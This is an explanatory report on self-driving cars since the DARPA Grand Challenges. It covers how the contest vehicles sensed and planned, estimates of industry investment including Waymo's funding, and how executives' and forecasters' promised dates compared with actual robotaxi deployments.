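# Self-driving cars since the DARPA Grand Challenges: the investment, the missed dates, and how far money shortened the wait

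## What was being attempted, and how far had it come by 2007?

A self-driving car uses sensors and software to do the driver's work. Universities and armies have experimented with such vehicles since the 1980s, but today's industry grew out of three contests that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran between 2004 and 2007. In 2004 the best entrant covered a little over 7 miles of a 142-mile desert course. In 2005 five vehicles finished a course of similar length, and in 2007 six completed a course through a mock town with moving traffic. Companies and investors later put about $100 billion into the technology, by one 2022 count, and many of them promised results for around 2020. Driverless taxis did arrive, but years later and at first only in a few mapped areas.

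People use "self-driving" for two different goals. One is a driverless car, which operates on public roads with nobody in it who is responsible for driving. The other, full autonomy, is a much larger goal. It means a car that can drive anywhere, in any conditions a human driver could manage, with no human help. A company can run driverless cars in one district of a city and still be a long way from full autonomy.

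### What the car has to do

Either goal requires the car to sense its surroundings, work out where it is, predict what other road users will do, plan a path and steer along it, all many times a second. Three contest vehicles show how engineers first handled these tasks: Stanley, the Volkswagen Touareg that won for Stanford University in 2005; Boss, the Chevrolet Tahoe that won for Carnegie Mellon University and General Motors in 2007; and Junior, the Stanford car that came second to Boss.

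Sensing relied mainly on lidar, which measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Stanley carried five lidars on its roof. Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006), in *Stanley*, put their reach at about 25 metres, enough for speeds up to 25 mph. To see farther, the team used a camera. Software learned the colour and texture of the ground just ahead that the lasers had shown to be clear, then searched the rest of the picture for similar ground. The team estimated that without the camera Stanley would have needed about 7 hours 5 minutes to finish, almost exactly the second-place car's time.

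Satellite positioning alone cannot keep a car in its lane. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, writes in *Toward Robotic Cars* that, even combined with motion sensors, it is typically wrong by a metre or more. Junior's software reduced the error to a few centimetres by matching what the lasers detected, including painted lane lines, against a stored map. Boss had a similar system. Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues (2008) judged in *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* that without it their car would probably have spent a significant part of the 2007 race off the road or in the wrong lane.

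A self-driving car has to detect moving objects before it can predict where they will go. Junior's software compared successive laser scans and treated a spot that was empty in one scan and occupied in the next as a sign of a moving object, which it then tracked. Predicting an object's path is harder, because the path depends on what the object is and which rules it follows. Boss used a crude test that counted anything that had recently moved and that stood in a lane or a car park as a vehicle, so it would wait behind a barrel for as long as behind a stopped car. In one qualifying run, Boss stood still for about 20 seconds with nothing in its way, because the team had entered the shape of some lanes wrongly in the map and the software projected oncoming cars into Boss's path.

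Boss's planning software had three layers. One chose the streets, much as a satnav does. Another handled manoeuvres such as changing lanes or waiting its turn at a junction. The lowest layer generated a fan of possible paths for the next stretch of road, scored each for smoothness, closeness to obstacles and distance from the centre of the lane, and picked the best. Control software then moved the steering wheel, throttle and brake to follow that path. This last step was the most familiar, since aircraft and ships had long had autopilots.

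### The vocabulary of partial success

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades automation on a scale from 0 to 5. It first published the scale in 2014, well after the contests.

| SAE level | Who drives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The person, throughout | A car that only sounds a warning when it drifts out of its lane |
| 1 | The person, with help on either steering or speed | Cruise control that keeps its distance from the car in front |
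| 2 | The system steers and sets the speed, but the person must watch the road | A motorway assistant that holds lane and distance under the driver's eye |
| 3 | The system, in set conditions; the person must take over on request | A traffic-jam system that lets the driver read until it calls for help |
| 4 | The system, within set limits, with no person on standby | A taxi with an empty driver's seat that serves part of one city |
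| 5 | The system, anywhere a human could drive | A car that could take any trip, in a snowstorm or on an unmapped farm track |

A level means little without knowing the operational domain, which is the places, roads, speeds and weather in which a system is approved to drive itself. Boss's domain in 2007 was the closed streets of one disused air base, in daylight, at up to 30 mph, with a map the organisers supplied. Boss would be roughly Level 4 on the SAE scale, the same level as a self-driving taxi service covering a whole city.

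While a system is still in development, a safety driver sits in the car and takes over when it fails. Stanley kept its pedals and steering wheel for this reason and had override buttons by the driver's seat. A person rode in it during tests but not during the race. A disengagement occurs whenever the safety driver takes over or the system hands back control. The Stanford team kept an early version of a disengagement statistic, the average distance between failures that forced a human driver to step in. This distance rose from about 1 mile in December 2004 to 20 miles by July 2005, and the car drove the last 418 miles before the qualifying rounds without any such failure. The system had improved perhaps a hundredfold in nine months, though on desert tracks without traffic.

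In remote assistance, staff elsewhere see the car's camera images and advise it. No contest car had it, but Urmson and colleagues wished for something like it. They counted three moments in the four-hour final of 2007 when a person's help might have been useful to Boss, and estimated that it would have saved about 15 minutes. At one junction, Boss queued behind another vehicle. The vehicle drove off, but a software fault left it on Boss's list of obstacles. After a long wait, Boss turned round and took a 2.7 km detour, although anyone looking through the cameras could have seen that the road was clear.

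### Before the contests

DARPA funded self-driving research long before it offered prizes. In 1984 it began a programme that supported the Autonomous Land Vehicle and Navlab, a computer-filled van that Carnegie Mellon built in 1986. In 1995 a later Carnegie Mellon car crossed the United States, steering itself most of the way while researchers on board worked the throttle and brake. By then the engineer Ernst Dickmanns and his colleagues in Germany had built a passenger car that followed the road by camera.

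These cars could hold a lane on an open highway, with a person ready at the wheel. They did not handle junctions or negotiate with other drivers in town traffic. *Motion Planning in Urban Environments* (Ferguson, Howard and Likhachev, 2008) describes on-road work up to the contests as limited to very simple manoeuvres such as lane keeping. More ambitious autonomous driving took place off road, where there was no other traffic.

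### Three races

DARPA held the contests to help meet a military goal set by Congress, that a third of the army's ground combat vehicles should be unmanned by 2015. According to Urmson and colleagues, the consensus was that existing research programmes would not meet it. DARPA hoped that a prize would bring in people from outside the usual defence contractors.

For the first Grand Challenge, on 13 March 2004, DARPA offered $1 million to the fastest vehicle to complete the route from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada, in under ten hours with nobody on board. Fifteen vehicles took part. One crashed into a fence, another went into reverse after encountering sagebrush, and some never moved. Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm went farthest, covering about 7.3 miles (DARPA's own accounts round this to 7 and to 7.5), or about 5 percent of the route, before getting stuck after a hairpin bend. Nobody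 won the prize. The next day the agency announced that it would try again, as DARPA (2014) recalled on the tenth anniversary.

DARPA doubled the prize to $2 million, and 195 teams applied. After videos, site visits and a week of qualifying runs, 23 vehicles started on 8 October 2005 on a 132-mile loop of dry lake beds, gravel roads and mountain passes. Stanley won in 6 hours, 53 minutes and 8 seconds, an average of 19.1 mph, according to DARPA's report to Congress (2006). Two Carnegie Mellon vehicles finished within the next 21 minutes, followed by a Louisiana team's entry. The fifth finisher, a huge military truck called TerraMax, spent the night on the course and finished the next day, outside the time limit. All but one of the 23 got further than the best vehicle of 2004.

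Two features of the race help to explain how so much changed in only nineteen months. First, DARPA had told the teams that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could manage the terrain, so nearly all the remaining work was in software. Second, the organisers had made the driving much easier. Two hours before the start, they gave each team a file of 2,935 points that marked out the route, with the width of the corridor and a speed limit for each stretch. No vehicle had to choose its route or deal with traffic. When Stanley caught up with the car in front, officials stopped that car so that Stanley could drive round it as a stationary obstacle.

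Even so, Stanley made mistakes. Its laser data stalled 17 times, mostly between miles 22 and 35, and the mistimed readings put phantom obstacles on its map. Stanley swerved markedly in four of these episodes, once up onto the bank beside the track. This delayed the car slightly in the desert, but the same fault could have killed someone on a street with oncoming cars.

All this was cheap by later standards. DARPA spent about $7.8 million running the 2005 event, plus the prize. Stanford's team had formed only in July 2004 and had about 50 people, with sponsors such as Volkswagen and Intel.

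The Urban Challenge of 3 November 2007 tested some of the driving conditions that the desert races had left out. DARPA turned the former George Air Force Base in Victorville, California, into a town course with junctions, car parks and roadblocks, and required the vehicles to obey California traffic law. It paid some teams up to $1 million each towards development and offered prizes of $2 million, $1 million and $500,000. Of the 89 teams that entered, 11 reached the final. They got the map two days ahead, but learned which checkpoints to visit, and in what order, only five minutes before the start. According to DARPA's account of the day, thirty Ford Tauruses with professional drivers circulated among the robots to add traffic. Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007) reported that 150 officials judged the driving using the state's driver handbook.

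Almost half the field was out by mid-morning. TerraMax went astray in a car park, and officials stopped it just before it would have hit a building. The cars from Cornell and MIT bumped sides at low speed while trying to share a lane. Six vehicles finished the 85 km (53-mile) course, three without human intervention and three with minor help. Boss won in 4 hours and 10 minutes, averaging about 14 mph. Junior came second and Virginia Tech's Odin third. All three made mistakes. Boss twice made an unnecessary U-turn, Junior repeated one section because of a software bug, and a positioning error put Odin partly off the road for some of the race.

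### What the contests left out

Urmson and colleagues acknowledged that the course was much easier than a city. The vehicles faced no pedestrians, traffic lights, dense traffic or varied weather. The human drivers were professionals in cars with safety cages, and they knew they were sharing the road with robots. A chase vehicle with an emergency stop followed each contestant. Drivers in ordinary traffic also settle many small conflicts by waving, glancing or easing off to let someone in, and Boss could not read these signals.

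Thrun points out that none of the contests tested a car on new roads, shifted lanes or construction zones that alter the flow of traffic. A car in daily use will encounter all of these, though each is rare on any one trip.

The contest's largest omission was a test of reliability over time. The six finishers of 2007 covered about 320 miles between them, less than an ordinary American motorist drives in a month, and half of them needed human help. A human driver usually goes years without a serious crash. A race of a few hours can prove that a car is able to drive, but it gives almost no evidence of how often the car would fail over years of service, and rare failures take the longest to find and remove. Thrun wrote that every component would have to become orders of magnitude more reliable, and that the contest systems were "still far too unreliable for practical use".

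No one knew how to prove such a car safe, either. Carnegie Mellon's team had tested Boss against a playbook of more than 250 driving situations and driven it more than 3,000 km in 16 months. The team thought this method had worked well for a race but would probably not be enough for a product, since engineers can too easily tune a car to pass a known set of tests. They said that verifying urban driving systems was an unsolved problem.

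Even so, Urmson and colleagues expected autonomous vehicles in the not too distant future, and Thrun argued that the main elements were in place and that the way forward was to "invest massively". In 2009 Google started a self-driving car project, which later became Waymo. Thrun ran it, and Urmson, formerly technical director of the Boss team, joined him.

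## How much money went in, from whom, and when?

Google spent $1.1 billion on its self-driving programme from its start in 2009 to the end of 2015, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Google Has Spent Over $1.1 Billion on Self-Driving Tech*. It kept the cost secret until 2017, when a court filing revealed it by accident. Waymo was suing Uber over trade secrets and had not yet earned much from the technology, so it wanted damages based on what the technology had cost to build. A Waymo financial analyst explained the calculation under oath, and the redacted transcript still showed the figure in a question from Uber's lawyer.

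Waymo had a reason to estimate high, since a higher cost meant higher damages, and it gave the same $1.1 billion as the cost of each of several trade secrets. Still, the figure is unusually well defined, because it covers all of one programme's spending and nothing else. It averages about $160 million a year, roughly twenty times what DARPA spent running the 2005 race.

Other companies then paid similar or larger sums to catch up. General Motors bought the San Francisco start-up Cruise for $1 billion in March 2016, and that August Uber bought Otto, a maker of self-driving trucks, for a reported $680 million. In February 2017 Ford put $1 billion into Argo AI, a start-up two months old. A month later Intel agreed to pay $15.3 billion for Mobileye, an Israeli firm whose cameras and software assist human drivers. The total of these deals is a poor measure of spending on engineering, because Ford's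 money was meant to fund Argo's future work, whereas most of Intel's went to Mobileye's shareholders.

### Why the published totals differ

Some published totals count what companies spent on development, while others count announced deals, in which one firm invests in another or buys it. The deal totals are much larger.

Amir Efrati's *Money Pit*, in The Information, is the best-known count of development spending. It found that 30 companies had spent at least $16 billion on fully self-driving cars by early 2020 and had earned little or no revenue from them. Waymo, Cruise and Uber accounted for half, and Apple, Baidu, Ford and Toyota for most of the rest. A summary on prog.world gives about $3 billion each for Waymo and Cruise, which leaves about $2 billion for Uber. Uber's filing for a stock-market listing supports that order of magnitude. According to TechCentral, the filing showed research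 costs of $230 million in 2016, $384 million in 2017 and $457 million in 2018 for the unit that built self-driving cars, or $1.07 billion in total. Those costs also covered some other projects, including a flying car.

*Gauging investment in self-driving cars*, a study by the Washington think tank Brookings, found more than 160 investments, partnerships and acquisitions between August 2014 and June 2017, with announced values of close to $80 billion. Its researchers searched press reports, company filings and venture capital databases for deals involving developers of self-driving systems, chip makers, sensor and mapping firms, car-parts suppliers and ride-hailing companies. Intel's purchase of Mobileye, which fell within the period, would alone make up almost a fifth of the total. The count leaves out programmes that a parent company pays for from its own budget, as Google did, because they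 involve no deal. It also misses much of China, because the researchers used only English-language sources. They presumed that the true worldwide figure was significantly higher.

The $100 billion figure comes from *Self-Driving Cars Are Going Nowhere* (Chafkin, 2022), a Bloomberg Businessweek article on how little the industry had delivered. In a passage quoted in Jalopnik's *$100 Billion And 10 Years Of Development Later*, Chafkin wrote that investors had bet "something like $100 billion" and attributed the figure to the consultancy McKinsey. The wording is loose, so the figure is best read as a round number for investment in the whole industry.

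McKinsey's more recent figure is more than twice as large. *The road ahead for mobility investment*, which draws on a July 2025 article, puts disclosed investment in autonomous technology since 2010 at $231 billion. It lists electric vehicles ($351 billion) and shared transport ($234 billion) separately, so the autonomous figure should mostly exclude ride-hailing firms such as Uber.

| Total | Period | What it counts | What it leaves out |
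|---|---|---|---|
| $1.1 billion (IEEE Spectrum) | 2009–2015 | All spending by Google's project | Every other company |
| At least $16 billion (The Information) | Up to early 2020 | Development spending by 30 companies | Smaller firms and much of the cost of acquisitions |
| About $80 billion (Brookings) | August 2014 to June 2017 | Announced investments, partnerships and acquisitions, including chips, sensors and fleet operators | Most in-house budgets and many Chinese deals |
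| About $100 billion (Chafkin) | Up to 2022 | Investors' bets on the industry, from McKinsey | Probably in-house budgets |
| $231 billion (McKinsey) | From 2010 | Disclosed investment in autonomous technology, including chips and driver assistance | In-house budgets |

New money explains only a small part of the jump from $100 billion to $231 billion. Geurkink (2025), in *Q4 2024 Mobility Tech VC Trends*, a report by the data firm PitchBook, put worldwide venture investment in autonomous driving at $10.8 billion in 2024, 280 percent more than in 2023. That implies about $2.8 billion for 2023, for a two-year total of less than $14 billion. Takeovers and stock-market listings would add to this, but most of the difference probably comes from what McKinsey counts.

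McKinsey's July 2025 article *Looking under the hood* shows how broad its autonomous category is. It attributes the category's large deals partly to demand for semiconductors and continued investment in driver assistance. It also names the $5 billion stock-market listing of ARM, a British firm whose processor designs are in most of the world's smartphones, among the deals behind recent investment in autonomous and electric technology. McKinsey's database includes $31.5 billion of deals in ARM and $17.4 billion in Mobileye. If McKinsey counts both as autonomous technology, as seems likely, they make up more than a fifth of the $231 billion, though neither company has ever run a robotaxi service.

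The boundary has also moved over time. McKinsey's first count, *111 Mrd. US-Dollar seit 2010*, found $111 billion of disclosed deals across all kinds of new transport technology. The update, *Start me up*, used broader definitions and found $220 billion. *McKinsey reveals the $bns spent on mobility* (Spencer, 2021) put the total for all mobility at nearly $330 billion by 2021, including $23 billion for radar and camera technology for self-driving vehicles.

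Deal counts also understate what carmakers spent, because they leave out in-house research, where carmakers do much of their work. McKinsey found that carmakers supplied only 8.8 percent of outside investment in new transport technology after 2010, with technology companies, venture capital and private equity providing nearly all the rest. *Start me up* found that carmakers made less than a tenth of the investments but held about 85 percent of the relevant patents. It identified SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, as the largest financial backer, with more than $9 billion in autonomous driving.

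### The rise, the fall and the recovery

No single source gives a yearly figure for self-driving alone from 2015 to 2026, but three series overlap enough to show the pattern. PitchBook's series is the longest, but it covers all mobility technology, including electric cars, scooters and food delivery. In *State of Robotics* (2025), the venture capital firm F-Prime used PitchBook data to isolate companies that build self-driving cars, trucks and delivery vehicles for public roads. Its series excludes China. Vidal and Gupta (2026) of S&P Global tracked worldwide private investment in autonomous vehicles and their suppliers over the latest years.

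| Year | All mobility technology, worldwide (Geurkink) | Self-driving companies in the Americas, Europe and Israel (F-Prime) | Autonomous vehicles and suppliers, worldwide (Vidal and Gupta) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $10.0bn | | |
| 2015 | $25.6bn | | |
| 2016 | $38.3bn | | |
| 2017 | $35.3bn | | |
| 2018 | $58.7bn | | |
| 2019 | $60.9bn | | |
| 2020 | $50.9bn | $8.2bn | |
| 2021 | $94.0bn | $9.7bn | |
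| 2022 | $42.6bn | $4.1bn | |
| 2023 | $26.5bn | $2.4bn | |
| 2024 | $27.2bn | $8.4bn | |
| 2025 | | | $10.2bn |
| 2026, to 28 April | | | $23.3bn |

The boom began in 2015 and 2016. Brookings found that most of the deals in its sample were made in the last two years of the period it studied, and that the pace picked up during 2016. It expected investment in 2018 alone to substantially exceed the $80 billion of the previous three years, but that almost certainly did not happen. PitchBook counted $58.7 billion for all kinds of mobility companies that year, although its total excludes takeovers, which Brookings included.

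Investment peaked in 2021, and by 2023 funding for self-driving companies in F-Prime's series had fallen by three-quarters. Fourteen autonomous-technology companies that had recently gone public had lost an average of 81 percent of their market value by October 2022, according to a Crunchbase study cited in *A long, cold winter is here for self-driving cars* (Oreskovic, 2022). Some of the money spent in 2022 did not fund research. According to CryptoRank, General Motors bought out SoftBank's stake in Cruise for $2.1 billion, and SoftBank never paid the $1.35 billion it had promised to give Cruise when its cars were ready for commercial use.

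Investment began to recover in 2024, but the recovery reached only a few companies. Waymo's $5.6 billion round made up two-thirds of F-Prime's total for the year, and the six rounds above $100 million made up nearly all of that total. PitchBook's worldwide data show the same concentration, as the number of autonomous-driving deals fell by more than a fifth while their total value almost quadrupled.

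The 2026 figure is already higher than any full year since at least 2017, but Waymo's $16 billion round accounts for more than two-thirds of it. The next-largest deal, $1.75 billion, went to Saronic, which builds unmanned boats. Without these two deals, the total for the first four months of the year is about $5.5 billion, still a faster pace than in 2025, when the full-year total was $10.2 billion.

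### Waymo's funding

Waymo has raised far more than any other self-driving company, and much of the money came from its parent, Alphabet, which also owns Google. PitchBook put the total at $11.1 billion by the end of 2024. About half of that came from a funding round that Alphabet led in October 2024.

The $16 billion round of February 2026, the largest in the industry's history, followed the same pattern. Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026) reported that the round valued Waymo at $126 billion, including the new money. Three new investors led the round, the venture firms Sequoia Capital and DST Global and the investment group Dragoneer. But Fortune (2026), citing people familiar with the talks, had reported the day before the announcement that Waymo's parent, Alphabet, would provide about $13 billion. Waymo confirmed that Alphabet was taking part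 but did not say how much it put in. If Fortune's report is right, outsiders supplied only about $3 billion.

In October 2026 Waymo borrowed money for the first time, taking a $5 billion loan led by the investment firms Pimco, Blackstone and Sixth Street. It had originally sought about $3 billion. Dina (2026), in *Complement our equity financing with debt*, relayed a Bloomberg report that the interest rate was 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark. That margin alone would cost Waymo about $260 million a year. The loan brings the company's total fundraising to about $32 billion, more than 80 percent of it since October 2024. In early December the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (2026) carried a report of early talks on a further deal of about $500 million, at a valuation of about $140 billion. That money would buy shares from Waymo's employees, so it would not add to the company's budget.

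Alphabet does not report Waymo's costs separately but includes them in Other Bets, a group of smaller businesses. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reported that Other Bets lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, compared with a loss of $1.43 billion a year earlier. That quarterly loss was almost twice what Google's project had spent in its first seven years. Not all of the loss was Waymo's, and Waymo's share included the cost of running taxis in 15 cities as well as research.

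### Cars and depots

Waymo plans to spend its recent funding mainly on expansion. When it announced the February round, it said the funds would help it enter more than 20 additional cities, and it gave a similar purpose for the loan. Eastmoney, citing the news site Semafor, reported that Waymo plans to use the loan to increase its fleet from 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027.

The market research firm Sacra, in *Booking.com of robotaxi*, puts the price of a robotaxi at $50,000 to $175,000. At those prices, 16,000 more cars would cost $0.8 billion to $2.8 billion, excluding depots, charging and staff. A larger fleet helps research somewhat by producing more driving data, but its main purpose is to sell rides with a system that already works in the cities concerned. McKinsey sees the same shift from development to deployment across the industry, and notes that deployment inherently needs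 more money.

### How much went on the driving problem itself?

No published total isolates the cost of getting a car to drive itself, that is, the cost of engineers, test cars, safety drivers, computing and simulation. Estimating a rough range up to the end of 2025 requires three components.

The estimate starts with The Information's figure of $16 billion in development spending up to early 2020, then adds the money that self-driving companies raised afterwards. F-Prime's figures for 2020 to 2024 come to $32.8 billion, and Vidal and Gupta's figure for 2025 brings the total raised since 2020 to $43 billion. Some of that money paid for fleets and daily operations instead of development, and some was still unspent at the end of 2025. The low estimate therefore counts half of the $43 billion, and the high estimate counts all of it.

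The third component is spending outside funding rounds, such as Apple, Toyota and Baidu's spending on in-house work and the money General Motors gave Cruise directly. No source gives a total for this spending after 2019. The low estimate leaves it out, and the high estimate assumes another $16 billion, the amount the 30 companies had spent up to early 2020.

| Component | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
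| Development spending up to early 2020 | $16bn | $16bn |
| Share of the money raised in 2020–2025 that went on development | $21.5bn | $43bn |
| In-house spending in 2020–2025 outside funding rounds | $0 | $16bn |
| **Total** | **$37.5bn** | **$75bn** |

No direct evidence supports the assumption that half of the money went on development. The estimate is also inflated because the 2025 figure includes suppliers and makers of unmanned boats. Two other faults lower the estimate. F-Prime's series leaves out Chinese companies, and The Information described its $16 billion as a minimum.

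According to an earlier Bloomberg analysis cited by InsideHook, carmakers had already spent at least $75 billion on developing driverless vehicles, which suggests that the true figure is near the top of the range or above it. The $75 billion may include driver assistance, which carmakers often develop in the same departments. Even so, it is only about a third of the $231 billion that McKinsey counts as investment in autonomous technology.

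## What dates were promised, and how wrong were they?

Most of the famous forecasts of the 2010s put the arrival of self-driving cars between 2017 and 2021. How badly a forecast missed depends on whether the forecaster meant a driverless taxi service in one area, a car for sale, or full autonomy. A car for sale is harder than a local taxi service because it has to work wherever its buyers drive, with no depot or support crew nearby. Many forecasters did not say which they meant, and reporters often blurred the difference.

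### What the companies promised

Google's co-founder Sergey Brin gave one of the earliest dates. In September 2012, when California's governor came to Google's headquarters to sign a law on self-driving cars, Brin predicted that they would be commercially available within a decade. He said Google planned to work with carmakers rather than build cars itself.

The best-remembered date came from Chris Urmson, who was then running Google's project. In a TED talk of March 2015, *How a driverless car sees the road*, he first said that the timing was "hard to say because it's a really complicated problem". He then said that his elder son was 11 and could get a driving licence in four and a half years, and that he and his team were committed to making sure that didn't happen. Earlier in the talk, he had estimated that human drivers make a mistake that leads to an accident about once in 100,000 miles,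 while a self-driving system makes about 1,000 decisions in every mile. To match a human, the system could make only about one such mistake in a hundred million decisions.

That October a reporter asked Urmson when people might be able to buy such a car. He answered with the story about his son, and Fortune (2015) reported this goal, which he had set for his team, as a four-year horizon for sales. The boy turned sixteen in 2019, and Urmson, who by then ran his own self-driving company, Aurora, ruefully admitted that he got the timing wrong.

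Carmakers mostly promised cars that people could buy. Nissan (2013) said it would be ready with "multiple, commercially-viable Autonomous Drive vehicles by 2020", at realistic prices, and aimed to offer the technology across its range within two generations of each model. Its press release was unclear about how much of the driving the cars would do. Nissan promised "true independence" to elderly and disabled people, which suggests a car that needs no driver, but elsewhere described only "less input from the driver". The prototypes it showed could keep or change lanes on a highway and avoid collisions.

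Toyota also promised self-driving cars for 2020, according to IEEE Spectrum. The Next Web (2017) reported that by August 2017 Toyota had moved its date to 2021, the year Ford's new chief executive also planned to deploy them. Vanian (2020), in *Self-driving car companies hit the pandemic speed bump*, recalled a financial analyst who in 2017 made a "conservative prediction" of 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020. Stanford Magazine used the same figure in its headline, *In Two Years, There Could Be 10 Million Self-Driving Cars*.

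The industry kept setting new dates after missing earlier ones. Austin Russell, head of the lidar maker Luminar, told Vanian in May 2020 that the industry's assumptions "didn't come true". He then said Volvo hoped to sell cars by 2022 that would drive themselves on freeways while the person in the driver's seat slept. He thought several brands of self-driving car would be on sale at dealers by 2025.

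### Musk's forecasts

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, has made more of these forecasts than anyone else, and for years he put the goal one or two years away. The roboticist Rodney Brooks lists several of his predictions. In 2015 Musk predicted "complete autonomy" for Teslas by 2017, with regulators' approval a year later. In 2016 he said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by 2017. In 2017 he said that in about two years people would be able to sleep safely in their Teslas.

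Musk was as optimistic about the difficulty as he was about the dates. In December 2015 he told Fortune (2015) that self-driving was "a much easier problem than people think it is" and would take "thousands of people for two years". At an assumed $300,000 a year each, 5,000 people would cost roughly $3 billion over two years. Waymo had spent about that much by early 2020, and that year it opened a driverless service in part of one metropolitan area. Reason's *Sorry, Elon Musk! Driverless Cars Will Take Longer Than You Think* quotes a June 2016 interview in which Musk called autonomous driving "a solved problem" and said it was probably less than two years away.

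In April 2019 Musk told investors at a presentation on Tesla's self-driving chip that he felt "very confident" and expected the first Tesla robotaxis on the streets in 2020, according to Dennin's *Tesla Autonomy Day*. Some listeners took him to mean a million of them. Brooks proposed counting, on 31 December 2020, the Tesla taxis with no safety driver that the public could hail and pay for on ordinary streets. He predicted that there would be fewer than a million, and there were none.

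Tesla began a taxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat. Brooks (2026) reports in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that Musk said in October that the fleet of about 30 cars would grow to 500 by the end of the year, and in November that the fleet would double. Musk also wanted the service in Phoenix, San Francisco, Miami, Las Vegas, Dallas and Houston by the end of 2025, but according to Brooks it had reached none of them.

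The research firm Hudson Labs (2026) has catalogued 151 public predictions, on all subjects, that Musk made about Tesla between February 2019 and May 2026, or about one every two and a half weeks. In June 2026 CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk’s Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered* (2026) observed that his self-driving dates had been wrong for about a decade and still were. People were still arguing over whether Full Self-Driving, the software in customers' Teslas, was in effect Level 4 or only Level 2.

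### How the forecasts turned out

A few forecasters did much better. In 2013 someone at a London conference asked Brad Templeton, a writer on self-driving cars, when robotaxis would reach the city. He answered 22 June 2026, partly as a joke, but the date matched his real expectations. *On Making an impossibly accurate prediction on robocars* (Brad Ideas, 2026) calls the answer spot on because three companies were by then waiting for regulators to let them start. That is generous, since the services had not started, but the error is small for a forecast made thirteen years ahead.

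Urmson's forecasts also improved. By 2019 he expected that a few hundred or a few thousand self-driving vehicles would be in service within five years, and that they would be in a handful of US cities and towns in five to ten years and everywhere in 30 to 50, according to Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?*, which quotes a Slate interview.

The table groups the forecasts by what they promised.

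| Promise | Who and when | Claim | Due | Situation on the due date | When it came true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear | Brin, September 2012 | Self-driving cars commercially available | September 2022 | Waymo ran driverless taxis in Phoenix | 2020 as a taxi service; not as a car for sale |
| Local service | Templeton, 2013 | Robotaxis in London | 22 June 2026 | Three companies were waiting for regulators | Not by the due date |
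| Local service, at least | Urmson, March 2015 | His son would not need a licence | About September 2019 | No driverless service open to the public | 2020 in Phoenix, 2024 in San Francisco |
| Local service | Ford, August 2017 | Self-driving cars deployed | 2021 | Ford had no driverless service | No |
| Local service | Musk, April 2019 | Tesla robotaxis on the streets | 2020 | None | June 2025, but with an employee in the front seat |
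| Local service | Urmson, 2019 | A few hundred or a few thousand vehicles in service | 2024 | Waymo served three cities | On time |
| Local service | Musk, October 2025 | 500 robotaxis in Austin | End of 2025 | A planned fleet of about 60 | Not by the due date |
| Car for sale | Nissan, August 2013 | Several models with Autonomous Drive | 2020 | No model that could do without a driver | No |
| Car for sale | Russell, May 2020 | Volvos whose drivers could sleep on the freeway | 2022 | None on sale | No |
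| Car for sale | Russell, May 2020 | Several self-driving brands at dealers | 2025 | None on sale | No |
| Full autonomy | Musk, 2015 | "Complete autonomy" in Teslas | 2017 | Drivers had to supervise | No |
| Full autonomy | Musk, June 2016 | Autonomous driving less than two years away | Mid-2018 | Drivers had to supervise | No |
| Full autonomy | Musk, 2017 | People safely asleep in their Teslas | About 2019 | Drivers had to supervise | No |
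| Mass use | An analyst, 2017 | 10 million self-driving cars | 2020 | A handful of prototypes could drive without a safety driver | No |

Only promises of a local service have come true. EVMagz dates Waymo's first launch to 2020, in Phoenix, and its second to 2024, in San Francisco. Urmson predicted a wait of four and a half years, but it was five or six for a teenager in the part of Phoenix that Waymo served, and about nine for one in San Francisco. Brin's prediction was two years too cautious if a taxi service counts as commercially available. Musk told investors they would wait at most 20 months for Tesla robotaxis. They waited more than six years, even if a service with an employee in the front seat counts.

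The analyst's forecast of 10 million cars was off by a far larger margin. Late in 2026 Waymo, the largest American operator, had about 4,000 cars, or one for every 2,500 forecast.

Brooks keeps a chart of twenty predictions that major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen of them were due by the end of 2025, and he says that none has come true, even late. This verdict depends partly on his definition of self-driving, which excludes taxis that remote staff can advise. If remote assistance were allowed, some of the eighteen might count as having come true late.

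One dated forecast of full autonomy is still open. The programmers John Carmack and Jeff Atwood have bet $10,000, payable to charity, on whether Level 5 cars will be commercially available to passengers in any of the ten largest US cities by 1 January 2030. In *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, Atwood says they will not, because he thinks everyone underestimates the difficulty. For Carmack to win, the car must drive in all conditions short of a natural disaster or an emergency, so a robotaxi service like today's would not qualify, even if it covered a whole city.

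### Christiano's bets on ten cities

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wasn't selling self-driving cars, but he was also too optimistic. Early in 2016 he bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. Almost everyone he spoke to disagreed, so he made about a dozen similar bets. He put the chance of reaching ten cities by that date at 60 percent in April 2016, 50 to 60 percent in mid-2017 and under 50 percent by 2018.

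At the deadline, only Phoenix clearly qualified. Waymo and Cruise were also carrying passengers in San Francisco, but people there had to join a waiting list. Christiano wrote that in hindsight he should have said 30 to 40 percent. He thought 10 percent would have been about as unreasonable as 60, because the technology and the rules were by then mature enough for companies to deploy, and the date they reached ten cities could easily have shifted by years.

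In July 2023 he made a new forecast, with a median of about two and a half years, or around January 2026, for the public to be able to hail self-driving cars in ten of the 50 largest US cities. He was not very sure of this estimate, having first posted two years and raised it within a minute.

Waymo reached ten metropolitan areas on 24 February 2026, when it opened in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando (Associated Press, *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets*, 2026). The other six were Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Miami, Atlanta and Austin (TechCentral.ie, *Waymo robot taxis now running in 10 US cities*, 2026). By this count, Christiano's original bet came true about two years and seven months late, and his 2023 median was off by little more than a month.

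A strict judge would not accept that date, because Orlando is not one of the 50 largest US cities and the launch there was by invitation. Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) says the first rides went to people selected from a list of tens of thousands. The missing city soon stopped mattering. Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026) reports that openings in Denver, San Diego and Tampa brought the total to 14 by early September.

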